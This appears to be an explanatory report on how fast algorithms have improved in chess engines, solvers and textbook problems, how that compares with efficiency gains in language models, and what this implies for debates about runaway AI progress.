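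The general finding thus depends mostly on chess, with weaker support from Go and physics, and on an average of two kinds of solver that improved at very different rates. The research group AI Impacts restated the finding "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017).

### Exponential speed, linear ratings

Whether these records look fast or slow depends partly on the units. An Elo rating predicts results from the difference between two players. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player should expect to score

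1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of the available points, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, whether the players are beginners or champions.

A chess engine has to examine several times as many positions to look one move further ahead. Over much of the scale, each additional move of lookahead adds a similar number of Elo points. Going from one million to ten million positions a second therefore improves the rating about as much as going from ten million to 100 million. This is why the rating rises only linearly when speed doubles at a steady rate.

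Percentage accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Hernandez and Brown compare two gains of five percentage points, one from 89 to 94 percent and the other from 94.99 to 99.99 percent. After the first, the program still makes more than half as many mistakes as before, while after the second it makes about 500 times fewer. The slow gains in parsing look somewhat better when measured by errors, since going from 90 to 93.2 percent accuracy removes almost a third of them.

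In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used the chess record to argue against runaway AI progress in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but Elo ratings had risen only linearly. Felten reasoned that if designing better machines were like playing better chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would produce only linear growth in its ability to design its successor.

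He expressed this as an equation in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* log *I*

Over a long time *T*, the solution grows roughly like *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. Increasing the time from 10 years to 100 would multiply intelligence by only about 20. Felten said nobody could be sure that machine design works like this, but he found it very plausible. He thought people who predict an intelligence explosion should have to explain why machine design would not work this way.

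Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential progress. An engine that gains 50 points a year doubles its odds against a fixed opponent about every two and a half years, counting a draw as half a win. Felten answered in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential curve, or the reverse. The choice of scale should depend on which measure is most natural for the task. Chess officials had adopted Elo ratings long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

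Thompson and colleagues support Felten's argument here because they also found diminishing returns to computing power in measures unrelated to chess, which suggests the pattern isn't just a peculiarity of the Elo system. A tenfold increase in computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by about a third of a degree and predictions of how proteins fold by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale.

But a natural scale for comparing chess players may not be the right one for predicting self-improvement. Grace suggested measuring output in the same way as input. If an AI system improves AI software, the most useful measure of its output is how much more efficient the software becomes. Chess algorithms did improve exponentially in efficiency.

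Felten also assumes that a researcher of fixed ability adds a fixed amount to intelligence each year. But human programmers kept making chess engines more efficient by similar factors, which looks more like repeated multiplication. Suppose a machine's research ability grows only with the number of times its efficiency has doubled, as Elo does, and that this ability determines how many further doublings it achieves each year. If a machine with 10 doublings makes one more a year, a machine with 20 makes two. Progress would then accelerate even though each doubling added only a fixed amount of ability. This assumes that later doublings are no harder to find than earlier ones, which may be false, but the example shows that diminishing returns in Elo are not enough to rule out runaway progress.

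In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post in the Princeton CITP series, Felten said that almost nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Christiano replied in the comments that human output had grown faster than exponentially over most of history. Population growth, for example, had risen from about 0.001 percent a year to 1 percent. He expected limits to apply eventually, but thought growth might still have room to speed up before then.

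Chess also has a limit that may not apply to general reasoning. No player can do better than choosing the best move every time. Felten expected progress in chess to level off within a few years, citing research that put a perfect player's rating at around 3,600, only about 200 points above the strongest engine on his graph. It is much less clear what perfect general reasoning would be, or whether current systems are close to it. We could therefore learn little about language models from a slowdown in chess caused by approaching perfect play.

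### Why hardware and algorithms might keep pace

Hanson saw an early draft of Grace's report and was struck that algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as computer hardware. In 2013 he asked why, given how differently the two are developed. Huge companies design chips in carefully coordinated projects, while many small groups write algorithms and copy each other's ideas. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, far faster progress than in most other technologies.

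Hanson considered several explanations. Digital technologies might improve quickly because engineers can reason about them formally, but plenty of digital products had improved much more slowly. Chip designers and programmers both use software, so better tools might speed up both groups' work. Better algorithms might also make each new generation of chips possible, though this didn't match what he had heard about the chip industry.

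Hanson preferred the idea that better hardware leads to better algorithms. Programmers may have many decent ideas that they cannot test properly on their current machines. As computing gets cheaper, they can try more of them, and some turn out to be better than existing methods. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) also describes how faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments in a given time. Hanson later added that people may already know methods that only become useful on larger machines, because the methods have a high fixed overhead that is worthwhile only on big problems.

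Faster hardware can also be useless until someone develops a method that benefits from it. In the 1990s, some Go programs depended so heavily on hand-written knowledge that a faster processor did not improve their play. Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games to judge each move, needed fast machines to work well, and programs that used it became stronger with more computation.

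Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* also considers where better algorithms come from. If they came purely from theoretical insights, there would be no reason for the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress to match. If algorithms improve because larger machines make new methods practical, or because researchers can run more experiments, hardware progress would explain both rates. Epoch AI adopts this conclusion only tentatively.

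A common cause, such as how quickly researchers learn from one another, may also explain the similarity, but then other technologies with the same cause should have improved as quickly, and most haven't. There may also be little similarity to explain. Solver speeds took anywhere from one year to more than six to double, and Grace's estimates for chess are too rough to show that the two contributions were equal. The similarity could come partly from averaging very different fields, or from which fields people chose to record.

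By 2013, the speed of individual processors was rising more slowly, but computers were still gaining more processors that could work in parallel. Hanson's theory led him to expect slower progress in algorithms that must run their steps one after another, but not in those that can divide the work. He expected the others to slow by a comparable amount once parallel hardware also slowed. He concluded that governments should prefer to fund hardware research, and that algorithms that improve themselves are less likely to make huge gains on their own.

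The evidence on this in Grace's records is mixed. Progress in linear programming stalled after 2004, at about the time processor speeds began rising more slowly, as Hanson would have expected. But mixed integer solvers, which rely heavily on linear programming, kept improving rapidly in the same years.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar assumption about AI. Its model treats computation for experiments as the input that produces better algorithms. It uses a measure of progress from the evaluation group METR, based on how long people need for the tasks that an AI system can complete. In the model, if growth in computation slows, growth in the length of those tasks slows in proportion. This result follows from the model's assumptions, which the paper calls contestable, so it isn't independent evidence that Hanson was right.

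If he was right, chess engines and solvers, like language models, would need more hardware to keep improving.

### From these records to general reasoning

None of Grace's six areas measured general reasoning. Even speech recognition and translation were separate tasks with their own programs and tests. Breadth doesn't seem to explain the differences between her areas either. SAT and mixed integer solvers are both fairly broad, but SAT solvers had among the slowest rates of improvement she found and mixed integer solvers had among the fastest.

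Grace did consider generality, noting that developers sometimes give up speed to make algorithms easy to maintain and suitable for many problems. Some designers of staff-scheduling programs, for instance, wanted their methods to work on a wide range of problems rather than get the best score on each one. Grace pointed out that such trade-offs make an algorithm slower than it could be, but that their effect on its rate of improvement is unclear.

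Epoch AI notes that researchers can do better on a collection of test pictures by inventing a learning method that also works elsewhere, or by finding tricks that help only with those pictures. A record of progress on that task includes both kinds of improvement, so it will tend to overstate how quickly general methods are improving, even if the measurements are accurate.

Machine learning is the area most closely related to today's general-purpose software, and it is also where the 2013 record was the worst guide to later progress. Extending those curves would have led someone to expect small gains that were increasingly hard to achieve. AlexNet was already a sign that this might be wrong, and by 2017 AI Impacts was warning that Grace's summary did not cover the faster progress since. Her rough ratio held up better than the trends in accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022)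 found that algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to progress in recognising images, which fits her range well.

The records are weaker evidence on whether extra research effort would speed up progress, because Grace had little data on effort. Face recognition improved greatly in the years before her report, but the US Defense Department also doubled its yearly spending on biometrics between 2007 and 2011, from about $377 million to $770 million. Without similar figures for the other areas, she could not tell whether a field had advanced quickly because its problems were easy to improve on or because so many people were working on them.

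## Whether only fast-improving problems get measured

Grace didn't choose her six areas at random, and people tend to keep records, hold competitions and write articles where something interesting is happening. They rarely do so for problems that have seen no progress in decades. This creates a selection effect, a bias that arises when cases are picked for a reason connected with what is being measured. If the bias is strong, her figures describe unusually successful special-purpose software, and comparing language models with them sets too high a standard.

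Measuring only fast-improving problems can make software progress look much faster than it is. Suppose there are 20 computing problems. Over ten years, programs for 12 of them don't get any faster, programs for five get 10 percent faster each year, and programs for the other three double in speed each year. The median improvement is zero and the average is 17.5 percent a year. Journalists looking for a good story write only about the three fast problems, so their readers conclude that software improves by 100 percent a year. If a general-purpose program then improves by 50 percent a year, it will seem slow to those readers, although it is improving faster than programs for 17 of the 20 problems.

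In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that algorithms had "vastly exceeded" processor speed as a source of progress in many areas. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that the council's data came from a single example, linear solvers. The council's report included a production-planning task that computers could finish 43 million times faster after 15 years, with processors accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and software for about 43,000. Hanson quoted this and other large speedups in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, his 2013 post on why algorithms keep pace with hardware, before anyone had established that typical algorithms do.

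### Areas chosen after the fact

Grace raised this objection herself, advising readers to treat many of her estimates as optimistic rather than representative. Her summary says that physics simulations and mixed integer programming came to her attention with their results already known. Mixed integer programming had attracted attention because its solvers had improved so much. She gave no such warning about chess. Programmers were already writing chess programs in the 1950s, so they can't have chosen the game for its later record, although people might have stopped keeping rating lists if the programs had never improved.

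Grace's remedy was to rely more on assessments planned before anyone knows the results. Competition organisers choose the problems in advance and publish the disappointing results along with the good ones, whereas someone writing a retrospective survey already knows which problems became easier. Grace took this approach in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group, to test whether funding speeds up research. She chose renewable energy as her test case before looking at the data, and found surprisingly little connection between funding and progress.

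Her records for SAT solvers include both kinds of evidence. On practical and handcrafted competition problems, solving time fell by about 19 percent a year. The researcher João Marques-Silva had separately collected problems to illustrate how fast the solvers were improving. One took 41 seconds in 1994 and 0.02 seconds in 2001, a fall of about 66 percent a year. Another went from half an hour to a hundredth of a second.

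Selection probably explains only part of this difference. Grace couldn't tell what hardware Marques-Silva had used, so faster machines may have contributed. The dates also differ, since his largest gains came in the 1990s and her competition data begin in 2007. In a later comparison, he ran solvers from several years on nine problems. On two of the harder ones, the 2008 solver needed about 27 percent less time than the better of two solvers from 2003, or about 6 percent less each year. On a third it was slower. So even on problems chosen to show rapid progress, improvement was slow after the early breakthroughs, at least with that solver.

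Competitions have selection effects too. Only 279 of the 1,294 practical and handcrafted problems appeared in more than one contest, and Grace suspected that organisers might keep those they expected to remain suitably difficult. Because the organisers publish the problems, programmers could also have tuned their solvers to the ones that were reused. Such tuning doesn't seem to have mattered much, since solvers improved more on the random problems, which were new each time.

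Selection can also happen within a task. Grace pointed out that it is easier to measure how well a program recognises speech in one setting than the range of settings in which it works. The quality that researchers can measure may improve faster, especially if they use the measurement to guide their work. This affects language models too, since developers can tune them to popular benchmarks.

Grace defended her sample by arguing that fast cases still show the high end of progress. One well-documented case is enough to show that software can double in speed every year for more than a decade, but comparing general-purpose with special-purpose software also requires typical rates. Still, the estimates for language models, at a doubling about every eight months, are higher even than the yearly doubling of mixed integer solvers. If selection has exaggerated the rate of progress in special-purpose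 software, language models appear to have exceeded even the exaggerated rate.

### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson wanted a list of problems that didn't depend on whether anyone had a success to report. They used the courses at 20 leading universities to identify 11 areas of computer science, and took one textbook from each area for each decade since the 1960s. Some areas had no early textbooks, so the total was 57 textbooks. They included a problem if a textbook author considered it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it. This produced 113 "algorithm families", each containing the different methods for solving one problem. They traced the families' history through more than 1,137 research papers.

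One way to measure progress in algorithms is by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*, in the worst case. For example, the maximum subarray problem asks which stretch of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest total. The first method, from 1977, needed about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for a list of *n* numbers. By 1982, a method needed only about *n*. That is about a trillion times fewer steps for a list of a million numbers, but only a million times fewer for a list of a thousand. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares the trillion-fold improvement with a 30,000-fold improvement in hardware over 30 years.

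To compare families of different ages, Sherry and Thompson converted the total gain over *t* years into a yearly rate:

yearly improvement = (steps with old method / steps with new method)<sup>1/*t*</sup> − 1

They could calculate this for 110 of the families. The last column below divides the number of times the median family doubled in efficiency by the number of times hardware doubled in power. The hardware count uses the 30,000-fold figure, or about one doubling every two years.

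| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement | Median doubling time | Median doublings compared with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years | 17% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years | 41% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years | 72% |

Grace's range was 50 to 100 percent of the rate of hardware progress. The median family's rate of improvement is well below that range for small problems, a little below it for problems of size one million, and inside it for problems of size one billion. The selection objection is therefore partly right, because her figures are too high for a typical textbook problem of small or moderate size but reasonable for very large ones.

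Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In most of those fast-improving cases, the first method took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplied the work, and a later method avoided this. One example is finding the best binary search tree, a structure for looking up stored items quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time, but two discoveries in 1971 made the work grow only slightly faster than the number of items, a greater gain than any realistic improvement in hardware could have provided.

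Language models improve by roughly 200 percent a year, according to the estimates already mentioned, which is much faster than the median family at any of the three sizes but slower than the fastest 14 percent. The comparison is rough because improvement in the families is measured by worst-case step counts, and improvement in language models by the computation needed to reach a test score.

Sherry and Thompson also found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Grace had found mostly smooth, incremental progress, but the two results are compatible. A chess engine combines many methods, so a jump in one of them may have only a small effect on its rating. Its programmers also make many small adjustments, which Sherry and Thompson's method doesn't count.

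### What the textbooks leave out

A problem with a clever solution makes a better textbook chapter than one on which every attempt has failed, so the survey may still over-represent successes, though probably less than a collection of news stories would.

But *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that around half of textbook problems already have algorithms whose number of steps grows as slowly as is mathematically possible. Some of these problems, such as maximum subarray, improved enormously before reaching that limit, and others may have started there. Researchers improved 34 percent of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, perhaps partly because fewer families had room to improve. We can learn little about general reasoning from a problem that never improved because its first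 solution was already optimal, since nobody has found such a limit for general reasoning.

Some of the families that show no improvement may also have improved in practice. If a new method still takes exponential time, Sherry and Thompson count the improvement as zero, because large problems remain impossible in the worst case. All known methods for SAT take exponential time in the worst case, so SAT solvers would show no improvement under this rule, even though they got faster on the problems engineers cared about, which are often much easier than the worst case.

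The survey also excludes methods that give approximate answers, which can be much faster. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every stop once. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. However, Li and colleagues studied 118 problems and found that only about a fifth had benefited substantially from approximation. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) found that nearly 80 percent of algorithm families had never improved in memory use. Adding approximate methods or memory use to the survey would therefore still leave many problems without improvement.

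Sherry and Thompson's survey has a more serious gap for the comparison with language models, because it covers only problems with exact answers and methods guaranteed to find them. They left out chess ratings and weather forecasts for this reason, and they also excluded tasks such as finding the edges of objects in a picture. Most of what people ask language models to do would not meet these requirements either. The survey is good evidence that earlier collections exaggerated progress on well-defined problems, but those problems are the least like general reasoning.

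### General-purpose programs that stalled

Selection also affects which general-purpose software gets measured. Researchers measure progress in language models because language models succeeded. Earlier attempts at general-purpose software took years of work and attracted large claims, but estimates of how fast such software improves rarely include them.

One of the first was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw created in 1957. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a textbook chapter, describes the aim as one program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description. The program compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action to reduce the difference. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. According to the encyclopedia article *General Problem Solver*, the program couldn't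 solve any real-world problem, because there were too many possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible 20-step plans.

UT Austin's course page *Problems with GPS* lists other weaknesses of the program. The program stored a complete description of the situation at every step, so it ran out of memory on large problems. Achieving one part of a goal could undo another part. The difference between the current situation and the goal was also often a poor guide to what to do next. For example, a chess player who knows the aim is checkmate still doesn't know how to open the game.

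Newell spent much of his career trying to overcome these limitations. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) credits him and his colleagues with vast progress toward generality over thirty years, ending with a system called Soar. But Ohlsson, a psychologist trained in Newell and Simon's methods, concluded in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) that their search for general problem-solving strategies had failed. Their theory that people solve unfamiliar problems by searching through possible steps did last. Both works are mainly about explaining human thought, and neither gives a figure that would let us calculate how fast the software improved.

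Cyc, the database of hand-written common sense, has a longer record. Its founder, Doug Lenat, reported in *CYC* that about 100 person-years of work had produced roughly a million statements. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), gives a final total of about 30 million statements, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. If the two counts are comparable, 20 times the effort produced 30 times as many statements. But Lenat had also predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start learning by reading and running its own experiments, and it never did.

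MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for use after 31 years. Liu, in *Cyc*, found no evidence that the system had general intelligence and added that the company's secrecy made it harder to judge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was milder in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calling Cyc neither a success nor a failure and pointing out that the company was still in business after 40 years. Cyc has no public series of test scores, so nobody can give it a doubling time. This is partly why the comparison leaves it out, and the selection objection predicts this kind of omission.

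Leaving out special-purpose problems on which software didn't improve makes progress in special-purpose software look faster than it was, and progress in general-purpose software look slow by comparison. Leaving out the General Problem Solver and Cyc has the opposite effect. The two errors could partly cancel, but we don't know how large either one is.

A chess record follows the best program of each year and ignores the many projects that went nowhere. For a fair comparison, we should also follow the best general-purpose program of each year from 1957 onward, rather than average the failures with the successes. Suppose the best program's efficiency was flat for 60 years and then tripled every year from 2017, when the transformer appeared, to 2026. The total gain would be 3<sup>9</sup>, or about 20,000 times. Spread over all 69 years, that is 15 percent a year, the same as Sherry and Thompson's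 median for problems of size one million. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much the starting date matters.

The calculation may also understate progress in the early decades. It assumes that the General Problem Solver could have matched an early language model given the same amount of computation, but no amount of computation would have let it write an essay. Measured by essay writing, the gain since 1957 is too large to quantify, much like the gain when a problem stops needing exponential time. By that measure, general-purpose software would be among the fastest-improving kinds rather than near the median.

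The right starting date depends on what one wants to predict. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that AI had made great progress in narrow areas since 1956 but very little in general intelligence. He concluded that people should lower their estimate of how feasible general intelligence was, though he still thought it was possible. This was a fair reading of the long record, but nothing in that record showed that rapid progress was about to begin. Language models' own record is the better guide to their progress over the next few years, because we already know that the approach works. If they stopped improving and researchers had to find a new approach, the decades of false starts would become much more relevant.

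The failures are weaker evidence about whether extra effort speeds up progress. Cyc took 2,000 person-years over four decades, an average of about 50 people at a time, which is far fewer than now work on language models. Its design may also have been incapable of general reasoning, however many people worked on it.

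## Rates of improvement estimated from released AI models

Unlike Cyc, language models have a long public record of test scores. For hundreds of them, we also know the release date and roughly how much compute went into training. Researchers use these data to estimate how fast the software has improved. The estimates are observational because they rely on models that companies and universities happened to build. Nobody trained a 2015 design on a 2025 compute budget, so researchers have to infer how well it would have done.

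### Two ways to estimate a rate

In the simpler method, researchers choose a score, find the first model that reached it, and then look for later models that reached it with less training compute. If the first model needed 10<sup>24</sup> operations and another needed 10<sup>23</sup> two years later, the compute required fell tenfold over the two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

The estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on which score researchers choose as the target. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tried several for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. The compute needed to classify 60 percent of the test pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved about every three weeks. An old design can reach an easy score with enough compute, so better methods seem to matter less. It might never reach a hard score, in which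 case researchers attribute nearly all the improvement to better methods.

Only a few models set the trend at any one score, so one unusual pair can distort it. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a 244-million-fold reduction (5<sup>12</sup>) in a year. Anson Ho, who gives this example in Epoch AI's newsletter, doubts that the difference reflects real software progress.

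The other method fits an equation to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simple one:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the software. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

e<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>

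Like Grace's method, this one attributes to software whatever improvement remains after subtracting the effect of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. The result is very sensitive to *k*. If Δ*b* is 0.3, the estimated gain is about 4.5-fold a year when *k* is 0.2 and about 20-fold when *k* is 0.1.

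The equation also does not account for improvements that vary with scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this makes progress between two years, such as 2020 and 2024, ambiguous. One can calculate how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or how much less the 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. Both calculations are correct, but if the newer methods reduce compute by a factor of 5 in small runs and 50 in large ones, the first gives a much bigger gain than the second.

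### Image classifiers and language models

These methods allow a fairly direct comparison between special-purpose and general-purpose software. A finished image classifier is special-purpose, but people build it in much the same way as they build a language model.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the results of classifiers from 2012 onward on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They estimated that better methods doubled efficiency every 8.95 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. Ho and colleagues adapted the approach to language models from 2012 to 2023. Their median estimate of the doubling time was 8.4 months, with an interval of about 4.5 to 14.3 months.

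Classifiers became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and language models about 2.7 times. The intervals run from 1.4 to 10 times for classifiers and from 1.8 to 6.4 times for language models, so language models could have improved considerably faster or considerably slower than classifiers. These estimates give no sign that the breadth of language models slowed their progress.

The choice of method affected the estimates more than the choice of task did. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a doubling time of 16 months for image classifiers by tracking a single score, the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 2012. This was an easy target by later standards, which tends to lower the estimated rate of improvement. Much of the gap between their 16 months and the 8 months for language models probably comes from the difference in method, so the comparison doesn't show that general-purpose software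 improves twice as fast.

Even the like-for-like comparison has weaknesses. Some inventions, such as the transformer, help with both pictures and text, so the two rates aren't independent. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they reason. Their estimate also leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

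Ho and colleagues found that extra compute contributed more than better methods to the overall progress of language models. For image classifiers, the two contributed about equally. This difference may be because general-purpose software depends more on growth in hardware, or simply because companies spent more on training language models.

Both estimates are out of date. The data on language models end in 2023, before companies began selling models trained to reason at length. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for language models is much wider, running from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 per year.

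### Newer estimates for language models

Many older tests are too easy for recent models, so no single test covers the whole period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Models that took several tests link them together, much as chess players who enter several tournaments allow everyone to be rated on the same scale.

To estimate *k*, the team used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in a family have the same methods and data but different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168, and among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year:

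e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 5.9

This is a gain of about sixfold a year, but the estimates differed across the three families. The first two implied gains of fivefold and fourfold, while the third, LLaMA 3.1, implied 20-fold, and the team couldn't explain why. The team's full range was 1 to 50 times a year.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. They found that within a family of models, task length grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. For leading systems, the maximum task length had been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. With unchanged methods, that growth would take about 14 times as much compute each year, since 3.3<sup>1/0.454</sup> ≈ 14. If developers used only four times as much, better methods have to account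 for the remaining factor of 3.5.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also got about that figure from their fuller calculation, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 37. Small errors matter here too. If the power were 0.4 instead of 0.454, the same arithmetic would give a factor of nearly five.

The highest of the main estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Scher applied the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025 and measured their performance with an index that averages ten tests. The yearly gain was about twofold at one score and 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the scores Scher trusted was 57-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

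As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute. But Alibaba had trained it partly on the outputs of larger models, and it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers already know that the goal is possible and can learn from the leading models. Frontier progress is more relevant to whether general-purpose software is hard to improve, and 57-fold a year probably overstates its rate.

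Some of the recent gain came from one large improvement, which was training models to work through a problem in many steps before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much initial training to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a test of difficult science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gain was around tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100.

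This was the effect of a single innovation, so it isn't a yearly rate. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. In the Claude models that Ho and Berg examined, roughly half of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer. The benefits were large in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but small or absent in a test of creative writing. This supports the argument that developers find it harder to improve abilities they can't easily score.

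In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and guessed that software was improving about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho added that the guess might change from one day to the next.

| What researchers measured | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2.5 times | 1.4–10 (95% interval) |
| Text prediction, original data | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.4 (95% interval) |
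| Length of tasks completed | 3.5 times | 2–37 (95% interval) |
| Combined scores on 38 tests | 6 times | 1–50 (across three model families) |
| Catch-up with earlier models | 20 times | 2–200 (80% interval, partly judgement) |
| Ho's overall guess | 10 times | 2–50 (80% interval, partly judgement) |

If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho thought this seemed crazy, given how similar the two designs are, and suspected that better training data explained much of the gain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

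Work from later in 2026 has not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still relies on the older figures for vision and text prediction. It also gives a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the roughly threefold improvement that *The Price of Progress* found in the cost of using models.

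One result fits poorly with very fast progress on every task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 saved versions of language models from 2022 to 2026. They used the earlier models to estimate the best score developers could expect from a given amount of initial training compute, then checked whether later models did better. The old limits still described the newer models well on four of six tests, but the limit in mathematics kept rising.

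If software improved tenfold a year at everything, newer models should have exceeded the old limits on most tests. Some tests may have left little room for improvement, or the gains may have been concentrated in subjects such as mathematics. If the gains were concentrated, a single rate for general-purpose software is an average of very different rates.

### Objections and replies

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. Scher found that faulty estimates for a couple of models had raised an early version of the result to 200-fold a year. A commenter then objected that the corrected result still depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the commenter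 withdrew the claim. However, the data did not include many of the leading companies' models.

A more serious objection is that Ho and colleagues assumed every company had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that companies' methods differ, and that companies choose how much data and compute to use partly because of how good their methods are. A company with excellent methods may be able to lead without a huge training run. Extra data will then look less useful than it is, and software progress will look too fast. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the error goes the other way.

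Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 percent a year. A moderate correlation in one direction produced an estimate of 93 percent, and an equally strong correlation in the other direction produced 16.5 percent.

Whitfill suggested that Ho and colleagues' growth rate might be nine times too high, because controlled experiments had found a much stronger effect from extra data than they did. If the whole estimate were too high by that factor, the doubling time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, about as slow as the slowest figure for SAT solvers. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had already attributed the difference in the effect of data to the size of the models they studied.

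The newer estimates are a better reply because they avoid much of the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the study of task length both measured the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods, and still found improvement of sixfold and 3.5-fold a year, respectively. However, both estimates depend on very few families.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with only 3 percent as much training compute. Counting only the small model's compute suggests a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but that leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The Rosetta Stone team therefore excluded distilled models from their main estimate.

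Scher thought there was no principled reason to exclude distilled models, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. That is reasonable for measuring how quickly developers catch up. But a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so gains from distillation are weaker evidence of how hard it is to improve the best systems. Companies also don't always disclose which models they distilled, so nobody can cleanly separate distilled models from the rest. The Rosetta Stone team got similar results when they included the distilled models.

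Tuning to benchmarks distorts measured progress more for language models than for chess engines. A chess engine is meant to win games, so tuning it to win makes it better at its purpose. A language model's test scores measure only a sample of what people want from it. Developers may train on problems very similar to the test questions, and some of the questions may end up in the training text. A later model can then reach an old score with less compute, even though its general ability has improved less than the drop in compute suggests.

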